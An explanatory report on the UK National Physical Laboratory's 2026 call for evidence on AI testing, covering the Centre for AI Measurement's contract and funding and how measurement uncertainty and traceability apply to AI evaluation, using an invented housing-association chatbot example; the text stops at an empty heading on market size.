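# The UK National Physical Laboratory's 2026 call for evidence on AI testing

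## The call for evidence and the Centre behind it

In September 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national institute for measurement science, opened a call for evidence on AI testing, evaluation and assurance. These are the ways people find out what an AI system does, judge the results, and show others that the system deserves trust. A call for evidence is a public invitation to send in facts and experience before an organisation settles its plans. NPL ran the call through its new Centre for AI Measurement, which has £10.5 million of government money for four years, and closed it at 23:59 on 9 October 2026. The answers are meant to help the Centre decide which testing problems to take up first.

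It cannot take up all of them, and people who work on AI testing would start in different places. Some would begin with measurement science, and others with the firms that sell independent checks on AI. There is also a case for starting where organisations already rely on AI, or with the most capable systems, whose failures could do the most damage.

### Who could answer, and what NPL asked

While the call was still open, Tom Crick (2026) described it in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, a post on his technology and policy blog. NPL wanted to hear from assurance providers, AI developers, organisations that buy or deploy AI, researchers, regulators and standards bodies. It asked them all the same core questions: where the capability to test AI falls short, what stands in the way of closing those gaps, and where public support would add value. Respondents could read all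 the questions before starting the online form, and could choose "Other" if their sector, such as the creative industries, was not listed.

Questions about the respondent's own needs were optional. This suits a researcher or a standards body, which may have views on the whole field but no AI system of its own. However, a hospital or a bank could also fill in the form without describing the case it knows best, and the Centre would find it hard to plan laboratory work from general complaints about a lack of good tests. Crick encouraged readers to give specifics: if a decision to use an AI system depended on something they could not test or verify, he wanted them to explain where the evidence was insufficient and what that meant for the people relying on the decision.

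The call's scope was technical. According to Crick, it concentrated on the foundations of assurance, by which he means methods, measures, tools and the infrastructure for running tests, but recognised that governance and regulation matter too. For example, a method for measuring how often a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice is clearly within scope. Whether the law should require the chatbot's maker to use that method is at the edge of the scope, although a respondent could presumably have cited the lack of such a requirement as a barrier.

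### Testing, evaluation and assurance

The three words in the call's title have overlapping everyday meanings, and officials have tried to distinguish them. In September 2025 the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) introduced a framework for government teams that build or buy AI. According to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), testing produces evidence, evaluation helps interpret that evidence in context, and assurance provides confidence.

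Suppose a housing association wants software that sorts tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. Its staff run the software on 1,000 old requests and find that it agrees with the original human decision on 950. This is testing, which means running a system under set conditions and recording what it does. The staff then look at the 50 disagreements. In 40, the software marked a dripping tap or a stiff door as urgent, which would lead to a wasted visit. In the other ten, it marked a gas smell or a failed boiler as routine. Evaluation means deciding whether a tool with that pattern of errors is good enough for this job, and the 95% agreement rate is not enough to decide that.

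Assurance goes further than testing, because the association has to satisfy its board, its tenants and perhaps its insurer that the tool can be trusted for this use. It therefore combines the test results with other evidence, for example that a member of staff rereads the routine queue every morning. The association or the software's supplier could do this work. If a firm that neither built nor uses the software does it, it is third-party assurance. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for the market in such services, describes assurance as providing ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems".

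The same example illustrates what NPL wanted to learn from its core questions. The gap might be that the association has no sound way to estimate how many dangerous requests the software will miss next winter, when tenants will describe different faults in different words. The barrier might be that gas leaks are rare, so 1,000 old requests contain too few to support an estimate. Public support might then mean a shared, carefully labelled set of repair requests from many landlords, which no single landlord has reason to pay for.

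Even within government, "testing", "evaluation" and "assurance" are not used consistently. The framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, gives the sequence of evidence, interpretation and confidence, but it also divides the work by what people examine: testing covers the whole system, including its user interfaces, data flows and connections to other software, while evaluation covers the AI model inside it. A team that follows the second usage would call a trial of the model alone "evaluation" before anyone had judged the results. When NPL announced the Centre in January 2026, it described assurance as "identifying and mitigating risks before they impact businesses or the public". Mitigating a risk means changing the system or the way people use it, which goes beyond measuring and communicating. Whoever reads the responses will have to work out which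 sense each respondent meant.

### Why a measurement institute

Metrology is the science of measurement. It covers how to define quantities, compare results and judge how uncertain a reported figure is. NPL's *National metrology institutes in artificial intelligence machine learning* explains that each country has a single national metrology institute. That institute maintains the country's measurement standards and links them to the international system of units. NPL, founded in 1900 and now at Teddington in south-west London, does this for the UK. For example, when a trading standards officer checks a greengrocer's scales against a set of weights, a laboratory has already checked those weights against more accurate ones, and the chain of comparisons leads back to the national standard.

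In *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, Paul Duncan, a principal scientist at NPL, argues that metrology offers the transparent and well-defined approach people need to check that AI systems perform as intended and do not perpetuate bias. Buyers and sellers trust a weight because the kilogram has a definition and any competent laboratory can repeat the weighing and get nearly the same answer. NPL would like claims about an AI system's accuracy or robustness to rest on something similar. People dispute how far the analogy with weighing applies, since there is no reference standard for fairness or good judgement.

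NPL has some experience with AI. One of its scientists, James Adams, works on biometrics in support of police forces that use facial recognition, which involves testing the systems and reporting how their performance varies between demographic groups. This work has much of what a metrologist would want, because the system either matches a face to the right person or fails to, and a laboratory can count the errors for each group. NPL is also a founding partner of the AI Standards Hub, which works on international standards for AI, and NPL has published a guide to building trustworthy systems called the Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence.

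### The contract and its four tasks

The Centre exists because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) bought it under a contract worth £10.5 million before value added tax and £12.6 million with it. The contract's estimated term runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030. DSIT published a transparency notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), on 7 January 2026, and a contract award notice with the same title half an hour later.

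DSIT gave NPL four tasks:

- to establish a centre of excellence that speeds up the creation of new tools for testing and evaluating AI systems;
- to create a research programme on good practice, evaluation and performance measures, "with a focus on highly capable AI systems";
- to support industry in developing, validating and verifying new assurance products and services;
- to coordinate the sharing of knowledge among the assurance sector, measurement scientists and international partners.

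The phrase about highly capable systems appears only in the research task, and DSIT did not define it in either notice. On a narrow reading, it means frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A broader reading would include much of the software that ordinary firms now buy, because so much of it runs on those models. The difference matters for the call because NPL invited evidence from anyone who buys or deploys AI, and a housing association's sorting tool may or may not count as highly capable. The other three tasks don't have this emphasis, so the contract also lets the Centre work on less capable systems, but it states a preference for highly capable ones in the funded research.

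DSIT awarded the work directly, without a competition. UK procurement rules allow this where only one supplier can do a job for technical reasons and no reasonable alternative exists. DSIT cited that ground without setting out the technical reasons, though they probably relate to the UK having only one national metrology institute. The choice of supplier also partly determined the approach. A university, a consortium of assurance firms or the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier AI for serious risks, would each have brought a different idea of what AI testing most lacks. Without rival bids, DSIT did not have to compare those ideas. The call for evidence, which came five months into the contract, was a chance for the Centre to hear some of them.

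The contract averages about £2.6 million a year before tax. By comparison, the government gave AISI £240 million at the 2025 Spending Review, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the national AI strategy. The Centre can pay for a research group and some projects with industry, but it could not develop tests for every sector that might answer the call, so the order in which it takes up problems matters a great deal.

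### Whether money remains for firms

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to support new ways of identifying and dealing with the risks of high-capability AI. Assurance start-ups could expect to bid for grants in a first round, which was to open for applications in spring 2026. Four months later, DSIT awarded NPL a contract for £10.5 million. The public record does not make clear whether that money came out of the Fund or was additional to it.

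Several accounts describe the Centre as part of the Fund. NPL called it "a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund" and said it would deliver on the Fund's objectives. ITPro's news report on the announcement, *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, presented the Centre as part of the £11 million, and Crick also described it as part of the Fund. If these accounts are right, and if the figures for the contract and the Fund both exclude tax, the contract used all but £500,000 of the Fund.

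Ministers and officials have tended to list the Fund and the Centre separately. In its January 2026 progress report, the UK government named the £11 million Fund and the new Centre as distinct measures and repeated that the first round would open in the spring. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 10 March, Kanishka Narayan (2026), then the minister responsible for AI, described the Fund as supporting new assurance techniques for "the most capable AI systems" and mentioned the launch of the Centre as a further step. In late July, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, still described the Fund as active, with money yet to be issued for research, pilot projects and prototypes. If the Fund and the Centre are separate, the two commitments add up to £21.5 million, and the whole £11 million could still go to firms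 and researchers.

The official statements are weaker evidence than they seem. The January progress report's passage on the first round repeats the roadmap's wording almost exactly, including the next sentence on possible support for regional AI adoption schemes, so an official may simply have copied it. The OECD entry also follows the roadmap closely and reports no round and no awards. Spring 2026 has passed, and no notice that a first round opened has come to light. Two other facts suggest that the Centre took most of the Fund. The two sums nearly match, and the purposes overlap, since DSIT's third task for the Centre is to help industry develop new assurance products. However, with tax the contract comes to £12.6 million, which is more than the whole Fund. It still seems more likely that the Centre took most of the Fund than that a separate £11 million is waiting, but only a government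 statement would settle it.

Firms need to know where to apply for support. In another parliamentary answer, *New Businesses*, on 3 March, Baroness Lloyd (2026) set out the government's support for start-ups that develop AI safety, governance and assurance technologies. She cited the new Centre and the Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to back promising British AI companies of all kinds. NPL has since suggested that some money may be available through the Centre itself. In *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, which advertised the launch, NPL told organisations that they would learn about "future funding and support opportunities", but gave no amount or date. If the Centre does hold most of what was once a grant fund, the call's question about where public support would add value was partly about how to spend that money.

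### From award to launch

The Centre took ten months to go from contract to official launch. The notices of 7 January 2026 were followed by a standstill, a short pause in which other suppliers can object. This ran until 16 January, and DSIT could sign the contract from 19 January. The government and NPL announced the Centre on 29 January, the same day as the progress report on the AI strategy. The contract term was due to begin on 1 April. NPL opened the call for evidence in early September, closed it on 9 October, and set the official launch for 10 November at its Teddington site. Every place at the launch was taken in advance.

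By then, a government reorganisation had moved responsibility from DSIT, which had awarded the contract, to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. NPL's launch programme listed Catherine Page, a deputy director at the new department, as the government's keynote speaker. She leads on policy for AI adoption across the economy and the growth of the UK's AI sector, which are also the government's reasons for paying for this work. Narayan had likewise welcomed the Centre in January largely as a way to speed up adoption, reasoning that businesses will deploy AI with more confidence if they have trusted tools for assessing it.

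For the launch, NPL presented the four contract tasks as a programme with three areas: advancing the measurement science behind AI testing and evaluation, helping industry develop and apply new assurance approaches in real settings, and improving coordination and skills across the wider field. That outline does not mention the focus on highly capable systems. NPL put more weight on making AI assessments more robust, repeatable and comparable, with a clear definition of what is being measured and a figure for the uncertainty.

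The speakers came from most of the groups with a stake in the Centre's priorities. A panel on measurement science was to include the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), a consortium that promotes quality standards for AI, a manufacturing research centre, and AISI. A later panel on shared priorities for the assurance field was to include Advai (a London company that tests AI systems for business and defence customers), the consultancy Frontier Economics, the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, and the trade association techUK. Neither panel had a speaker from an organisation that mainly buys and uses AI, such as a hospital, council or bank.

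NPL also promised to present the Centre's "initial programme of work" at the launch, a month and a day after the call closed. That left little time to build a programme from the responses, so the outline was probably already in place, and the evidence was more likely to affect the order of work within it. The agenda supports this. Its two short technical talks were both by NPL scientists and covered measurement protocols, which are written procedures exact enough for another laboratory to repeat a test and compare results. Adams was to speak on moving from frameworks to protocols, and Duncan on protocols in action, a title that implies NPL had some to show.

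As of early December 2026, no responses to the call, official summary of them or list of chosen priorities has been found. The two talks on protocols are therefore the best public clue to the Centre's starting point, which seems to be measurement science.

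## The case for starting with measurement science

NPL argues for starting with measurement science because buyers cannot compare suppliers' performance figures until the people who produce them agree on what they are measuring, how to measure it, and how uncertain the result is. Suppose one supplier advertises a chatbot that answers 85% of customers' questions correctly, and a rival advertises 88%. The two companies may have asked different questions, given their systems different instructions and marked the answers by different rules, and neither has stated a margin of error.

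Metrologists take it for granted that "a measurement reported without an associated uncertainty is incomplete", as Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) put it in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, a review of NPL's own research. Much AI testing falls short of that standard. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, and that some published results omit even basic error bars. All three are on the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US national metrology institute.

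Poor measurement also costs money. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, finds that current ways of assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and predicts that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins. For example, a regulator might allow a medical chatbot to give dangerous advice in at most 5% of conversations. If the test could be wrong by 3 percentage points, a cautious regulator would require a measured rate of at most 2%. A test that could be wrong by only 1.5 points would let the developer pass at 3.5%, with the same protection for patients.

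The argument is weaker when systems differ a lot. If one chatbot scores 85% and another 40% on any sensible set of questions, a buyer can reject the second without calculating the uncertainty. Measurement science helps most with close comparisons and results near a pass mark.

### Why a metrology institute should do it

People who agree that methods should come first disagree about who should develop them. The Royal Statistical Society complained in its *Post-election briefing* (2024) that results from different studies are hard to compare because evaluators lack standard criteria. It wanted the government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to fund a unit of statisticians and data scientists to develop them. It cited as a precedent a programme that the NHS set up in 1993 to assess the costs and effects of health technologies.

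NPL argues in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that a metrology institute can work with competing companies without a commercial interest in the result, and that it already belongs to an international system for keeping measurements comparable between countries. Writing as NPL's chief digital innovation officer in *Measuring Trust in AI*, Bhandari (2025) went further and described the laboratory's programme as groundwork for a global standard in AI assurance.

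The same NPL paper describes the weaknesses of such institutes. Scientific thoroughness makes them slow, and they have far less money and far fewer staff than large technology companies, so NPL thinks it would be unwise to compete with those companies or to run AI systems on a large scale. Most institutes also lack expertise in how AI affects organisations and society, and need partners who have it. NPL would leave the ongoing certification of AI products to regulators and specialist bodies. The institute would provide methods, reference data and some testing, and its usefulness would depend on whether others adopt what it produces.

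### Designing an AI test as a measurement

A metrologist starts with the measurand, the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. "How good is this chatbot?" is too vague to be one. Suppose the housing association that was considering software to sort repair requests also wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about repairs, rent and notice periods. To define a measurand, it has to settle four things:

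- **The system version.** The supplier may update the underlying model every few weeks, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.
- **The instructions.** The association gives the chatbot standing orders, such as to rely only on its own policy documents. Staff will reword these from time to time, so the association wants a result that covers any wording with the same meaning.
- **The population of cases.** It wants to know about all the written questions its tenants are likely to send in a year, including badly spelled ones.
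- **The scoring rule.** An answer counts as correct if it gives the right entitlement and deadline and contains nothing false. A reply that refers the tenant to a member of staff counts as incorrect.

The measurand is then the proportion of those questions that this version, under those instructions, would answer correctly by that rule. Changing the questions, version, instructions or rule changes the measurand. For instance, if the association decided that referring a tenant to staff was acceptable, the score could rise by ten points with no change in the chatbot. Perrier (2025) argues more generally in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales people choose.

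Testers often don't make clear which population of cases their results describe. If a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) contains 200 questions, a tester can report how well a system did on those 200 or estimate how well it would do on similar questions in general. NIST calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication covering the US government, NIST is concerned that testers conflate different measures of performance. A buyer nearly always wants generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain because the 200 questions are only a sample.

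The next step is to write the measurement protocol. For the chatbot, it would cover how to draw 200 questions at random from last year's messages, which settings to use, how many times to ask each question, what the markers may see, and what to do when the chatbot returns an error. The laboratory should also record what it did. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists what a complete record of a scientific measurement should contain, including the instrument's configuration, the raw signals and each step in processing them, and any known ways the method fails. In an AI test, the raw signals are the chatbot's full answers. If the laboratory keeps only the marks, nobody can later check whether the markers were too strict.

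Even with a good protocol, the score would vary if the laboratory repeated the test. A different set of 200 questions might be easier. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the chatbot may answer a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. A small change in the wording of the instructions can also affect the answers. Markers make mistakes too, whether they are housing officers or another AI model used to save time.

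The laboratory estimates how much each source could shift the result and expresses this as a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* gives metrologists an agreed way to combine these figures. If the sources are independent, the laboratory squares each standard uncertainty, adds the squares and takes the square root. Adding the figures directly would overstate the total, because independent errors sometimes cancel. The laboratory then multiplies the total by a coverage factor, usually 2, to get a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

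Finally, a second laboratory follows the same protocol. Suppose one laboratory reports 85% and the other 74%, each plus or minus 7 points. The combined uncertainty of the difference is about 10 points, so the stated uncertainties would not normally explain a gap of 11. Either the protocol left something unspecified or a laboratory overlooked a source of error. Perhaps one laboratory let the chatbot search the web.

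### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. The laboratory asks the housing association's chatbot 200 randomly chosen questions, once each, and markers judge 170 of the answers correct, a score of 85%.

| Source of uncertainty | How the laboratory estimates it | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Formula for a proportion: √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200) | 2.5 points |
| Wording of instructions | Repeats the test with several equivalent wordings | 2 points |
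| Grading | Asks experienced staff to mark a sample again | 1.5 points |

The sampling figure covers both the choice of questions and the randomness in the chatbot's output, because the laboratory asked each question only once. The root sum of squares is √(2.5² + 2² + 1.5²), or about 3.5 points. With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 85% plus or minus about 7 points, or 78% to 92%. If the association had set a pass mark of 80%, this test would not show whether the chatbot meets it.

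Suppose another laboratory tests the rival chatbot with its own 200 questions, instructions and markers, and reports 88%, with about the same uncertainty. The rival's score is 3 points higher, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 10 points. The rival could be anywhere from 7 points worse to 13 points better, so the association would be wrong to choose it on this evidence alone.

The laboratory would learn more by giving both chatbots the same test. If the 200 questions happen to be hard, both scores will be lower, and if the markers are strict, they are probably strict with both. These shared errors largely disappear when the laboratory subtracts one score from the other. Suppose both chatbots answer 161 questions correctly and both fail on 15. Only the rival gets another 15 right, and only the original gets the remaining nine. The rival still scores 88% and the original 85%, but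 they differ on only 24 questions, and the sampling uncertainty of the difference is 2.4 points, compared with 3.4 for separate samples.

The cancellation is only partial, because a wording that helps one chatbot may confuse the other, and a marker may favour one system's chatty style. If wording and grading each still contribute 1 point of uncertainty, the difference is 3 points plus or minus about 6. This is a much better comparison than before, but it still doesn't show which chatbot is better.

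Asking ten times as many questions would reduce the sampling uncertainty for a single chatbot from 2.5 points to 0.8, but the overall result would improve only from plus or minus 7 to about plus or minus 5, because wording and grading would contribute as much uncertainty as before. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also notes that repetition can reduce random error but not systematic bias. A marker who misunderstands the rule on notice periods will make the same mistake whether there are 200 answers or 2,000. The laboratory would do better to improve the marking guide. Alternatively, the association could commit to one exact set of instructions, which would change the measurand and remove the uncertainty from wording.

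The calculation depends on testers having found all the important sources of error, and on those sources being independent. If the supplier had trained its chatbot on the test questions, the score would be too high, and the plus or minus 7 would not include that error. Statistics can at least help with the known sources. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, uses models that divide the variation in benchmark results among its sources and estimate how difficult each question is. An evaluator can then see whether to spend the next £10,000 on more questions or on better marking.

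### Traceability without a physical unit

Traceability is an unbroken, documented chain of comparisons that links a result to an agreed reference, with an uncertainty at each link. For a shop's scales, the reference is the kilogram. Some AI systems fit into such a chain. NPL has developed a thermometer for furnaces and other very hot places that contains a small piece of metal with a known melting point. When the metal melts, the reading levels off, and an engineer can correct any drift in the instrument. Adel, Bilson and colleagues explain how NPL's machine-learning software finds the moment when melting begins and gives an uncertainty for it. The software's output yields a temperature that anyone can compare with the international temperature scale.

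Correct housing advice has no unit, but people in other fields already manage without a natural unit. The octane number on a petrol pump, for example, describes how well a fuel resists igniting too early in an engine. Laboratories find it by running the fuel in a standard engine and comparing it with mixtures of two reference liquids. The number means the same in Leeds as in Lyon because everyone uses the same procedure and reference liquids.

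For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of the reference liquids is a shared set of questions with agreed answers, maintained by a neutral body. The chain would run from the score to the mark for each answer, the marking guide, and the experts who used the law and the association's policies to agree the correct answers. Each link has its own uncertainty. If three housing lawyers disagree about 4% of the answers, for example, no laboratory can claim to know a chatbot's accuracy to within 1%. NPL proposes to supply standard data sets and quality-assured benchmarks. It describes its wider AI work as ensuring the traceability of measurement information through AI systems, which includes recording where data came from and checking software quality.

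NIST has gone further in practice by announcing, in July 2026, an evaluation programme with common data, metrics and scoring. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST keeps the test data hidden from developers so they cannot train their models on it. Researchers and other specialists can contribute data sets, and NIST will test leading models on them. Developers can therefore link their scores to the same reference, although no physical unit is involved.

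A reference set of this kind is less stable than a kilogram. Questions leak, laws change, and once most systems score 99%, the set no longer distinguishes between them. Its custodian has to replace questions and show that scores on the new and old versions are comparable. The traceability chain links a score only to what the experts agreed, so if they chose questions that tenants rarely ask, a fully traceable score could still mislead the association. This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is said to measure.

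Adel, Bilson and colleagues also argue that explainable AI, which tries to show why a system produced an output, supports traceability by giving users a common level of understanding. This stretches the term "traceability", because an explanation may help a marker see why the chatbot got a notice period wrong, but it does not link the chatbot's score to a reference.

Measurements can contain an error for years even when they are properly traceable to a physical unit. *Discovery and rectification of an error in high resistance traceability at NPL* (2025) describes an error in NPL's own measurements of electrical resistance, slightly larger than the uncertainty the laboratory had claimed. The system had been running for 14 years when scientists found the error. A formal comparison between laboratories did not reveal it, and they noticed it only through measurements of an unproven research device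 in the same building. The episode partly supports NPL's case, because the claimed uncertainty gave the scientists something to compare the error with. It is also a warning for AI testing, where testers have far less experience of what can go wrong and may have no independent method to check their results against.

### What NPL already advises developers to do

NPL had published a good deal on testing AI before the Centre existed. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three layers. In risk analysis, developers identify what harm a system could do and record it in a register. In software engineering, they build and test the system. In measurement, they choose metrics for the qualities that matter in the system's application and use them to constrain the system. Developers can move back and forth between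 the layers, so they may return to the risk register after a poor result for fairness.

Levene and colleagues expect metrics to work for technical qualities such as robustness and socio-technical ones such as algorithmic fairness, but do not extend this to social qualities such as accountability, which depends on who answers for a mistake. Their scheme also puts risk analysis before measurement, because a team cannot sensibly choose a metric until it knows what might go wrong. The case for starting with measurement science is therefore about where to put research effort, not how every AI project should begin.

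*Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), NPL's report MS 62, gives designers and developers more detailed advice, starting with the data. Developers should check its format, type and range, deal with missing entries, and look for groups with too few examples. A collection of brain scans, for instance, may include too few from healthy people, because doctors seldom scan anyone without a reason. Deleting a sensitive detail such as race is not enough to prevent discrimination, since a model can often infer it from a person's address.

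For training, they advise developers to match the model to the amount of data. A brain scan contains about a million data points, and a large model trained on only a moderate number of scans may memorise them and fail on new patients. For testing, developers should set aside data the model has never seen and use several metrics, because a single accuracy figure can hide serious errors. They should repeat the tests after each software change to check that the system has not lost any abilities. If the system will be used in varied places, they should also test it on data from a different source.

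The advice on uncertainty concerns individual predictions. A medical system should give a probability for each diagnosis, and developers should check those probabilities against what happened. Among patients given an 80% probability of having a disease, about 80% should have it. These probabilities are useful to a doctor, but they differ from the plus or minus 7 points in the worked example, which describes how precisely a test has measured a system's overall score. A system can give excellent probabilities even if its developer has tested it on too few cases to know its accuracy.

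To check for bias, MS 62 recommends comparing how a system treats different groups. By one common metric, software that decides school admissions should admit boys and girls at equal rates. Another metric, disparate impact, shows whether a system harms one group much more than others. MS 62 also suggests using artificial data to investigate bias, but its example from banking shows the limits of this idea. Women made up 56% of the customers who left a bank in a real data set. Adel, McCrory and colleagues trained a model on this data to generate artificial customers, and 57% of the artificial leavers were women. They concluded that rebalancing the data alone would not solve the problem. But their model had learned its patterns from the real data, so the close match is weak evidence about bank customers in general. They call for more real data or a closer analysis of the causes.

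Explainability is harder to measure. One doctor may accept an explanation of a diagnosis that another rejects. Researchers have no agreed metric, so Adel, McCrory and colleagues suggest assessing how satisfied the recipient is and favouring shorter, simpler explanations. However, an explanation can meet both criteria and still be false.

MS 62 concentrates on classification models, which put each case into one of a fixed set of classes. The housing association's sorting tool is one of these, so the report suits it well. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 old repair requests were urgent and the software missed ten of them. Its recall, the share of urgent requests it caught, would be 90%. If it also marked 40 routine requests as urgent, only 90 of its 130 urgent labels would be right, a precision of 69%.

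The chatbot is harder to test because it can give any answer, so someone has to judge whether each one is correct, and that judgement becomes a source of error. The wording of the instructions also matters. An AI agent that takes a series of actions, such as booking a plumber and refunding a tenant, would be harder still to test, because an early mistake can change everything that follows. Adel, McCrory and colleagues expect their advice to extend easily to models that predict numbers or find patterns in unlabelled data, but the Centre's contract with DSIT emphasises highly capable systems, most of which generate text or take actions. NPL's most detailed testing guidance is therefore strongest on an older and simpler kind of AI.

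### The Bushy House meeting

On 21 and 22 October 2025, NPL hosted an invitation-only meeting of experts from government, industry and academia at Bushy House, on its Teddington site. NPL's *Bushy House Scientific meetings* lists questions for the discussion, including how to measure the quality of training data, what types of benchmark each sector needs, and whether people can be confident in a non-expert's interpretation of an AI system's output. NPL considered many of these questions fundamentally metrological. That is plausible for training data, but whether a non-expert understands an output depends at least as much on the person's training and on good design, and metrologists have no special authority on either.

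Wright, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Measure of AI*, summarised the presentations and discussions. Stacie Hoffmann, who leads the Centre, introduced their report in March 2026. In a post with the same title, Hoffmann set out five principles for AI assurance in the UK:

- clear communication, education and accessible standards;
- assurance that depends on the context and on the risk if the system fails;
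- metrics for whole systems and their outcomes, with a shift from measuring models to measuring effects in the real world;
- transparency, explainability and accountability;
- evaluation throughout a system's life, and not only before an organisation adopts it.

Six months before the call for evidence, NPL had thus accepted much of what critics of laboratory testing might say. Crick makes a similar point about the call, noting that organisations may use the same system with different data, working practices and amounts of human oversight, so prospective users need to know how far a test result applies in their own setting.

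The principles are difficult to combine with comparability. A laboratory can compare two chatbots by holding everything else constant, but to learn how a chatbot affects tenants, the housing association would have to count how many got their boilers repaired in time, which also depends on the weather, the plumbers and the staff who read the chatbot's referrals. Timely repairs matter more to tenants than the chatbot's test score, but measuring them involves more uncertainty, and another laboratory could not easily repeat the study. One sensible compromise would be to develop common methods for scoring and uncertainty, and let each sector define its own measurands. The Centre would then need hospitals, landlords and manufacturers to explain what matters to them before it could write a useful protocol.

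### From frameworks to protocols

The life cycle and MS 62 are frameworks that recommend, for example, testing on unseen data, but they do not specify how many cases to use, how often to repeat the test or how to score a doubtful answer. Two laboratories could follow the same advice and get results that are not comparable. NPL subtitled James Adams's talk at the Centre's launch "Bridging the AI measurement gap", which suggests that NPL sees protocols as the missing step.

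NPL does not appear to have published any of these protocols, or a record of what Adams and Duncan presented. Their previous work suggests where the first protocols might apply. Adams has worked on facial recognition, and Duncan on data quality and on uncertainty in complex systems. NPL has also said that it will build a portfolio of examples, starting with medicine and manufacturing, and wants to offer on-demand services that provide confidence in specific aspects of AI systems. These are sensible places for a metrology institute to start because many of the systems classify images or predict physical quantities, but they would leave the Centre some way from a protocol for a general-purpose chatbot.

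NIST has published more on language models. It invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to testing language models and AI agents with automated benchmarks. The guide's practices are voluntary and preliminary, so it is less exact than a protocol. In a response to the draft, researchers at Princeton University drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models. They argued that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability, for which they had used twelve metrics, as an objective in its own right. By that standard, a protocol that only established the housing chatbot's accuracy would be incomplete. A chatbot that gets the same 15% of questions wrong every time and one that gives each tenant a 15% chance of a wrong answer would both score 85%, but they need different remedies.

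## The case for starting with the assurance market and profession

Even an excellent protocol for testing the housing association's chatbot would need someone competent to run it, and few landlords employ anyone who could. The association would have to hire a firm, but it knows as little about choosing an AI assurer as it does about choosing a chatbot. People who would start with the assurance market see this difficulty as a main reason organisations hesitate to adopt AI. They want the country to have enough competent firms with usable tools, and a recognised set of skills that buyers can use to tell good assurers from bad ones.

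In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government favoured starting with the assurance market and profession. The trade association techUK and BCS, the professional body for IT, broadly agree. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), investors now ask for assurance evidence before they commit money, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and some procurement teams are starting to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. After webinars on defence, finance, health and other regulated sectors, techUK concluded that organisations want assurance but no profession yet exists to provide it credibly.

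Many of techUK's members would profit from this demand, and much of its evidence comes from its own events. In an earlier analysis, the UK government found that demand and supply were both below their potential, partly because many possible customers did not understand AI's risks, the rules that applied to them or the value of assurance. Both accounts could be right, since a bank with a compliance department is more likely to ask for an independent check than a housing association is. But if smaller buyers don't know that they need assurance, training more assurers will not by itself lead them to buy it.

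### The September 2025 roadmap

Before writing the roadmap, DSIT consulted assurance providers, industry, regulators and quality assurance specialists, and found four problems. The first is the quality of assurance. The law firm Burges Salmon explains in *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* that it is unclear what standards assurance should meet because AI is still developing. The certifications then on offer for AI assurance also lacked accreditation from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which formally recognises certifiers and laboratories as competent. The second problem is a shortage of skilled people. A practitioner interviewed for *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article by the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, had pieced together her own training from standards, LinkedIn and software demonstrations because "there's no university course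 for this". Third, assurers struggle to get information about the systems they assess, and fourth, the development of new assurance techniques has not kept pace with AI.

The government promised one action for each problem:

- a consortium to work towards a future profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics;
- a skills and competencies framework;
- work on what information assurers need from their clients, which could lead to official guidelines or technical ways of giving auditors access;
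- the AI Assurance Innovation Fund.

Officials considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assurers use, or having UKAS accredit assurance firms (ICAEW, *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*). They chose to begin with individuals. UKAS can only accredit a firm against a written standard, and the existing standards were few and narrow. The law firm Wiggin (2025) also quotes the roadmap's statement that the market is too young for general certification requirements.

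Starting with the profession makes sense while testing methods are unsettled. A trained assurer would not need a standard to see that the housing association's 1,000 old repair requests contained too few gas leaks for a fair test. But two equally competent assurers might design different tests and report results that the association could not compare, which is the problem NPL wants to solve first.

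### How big the market is

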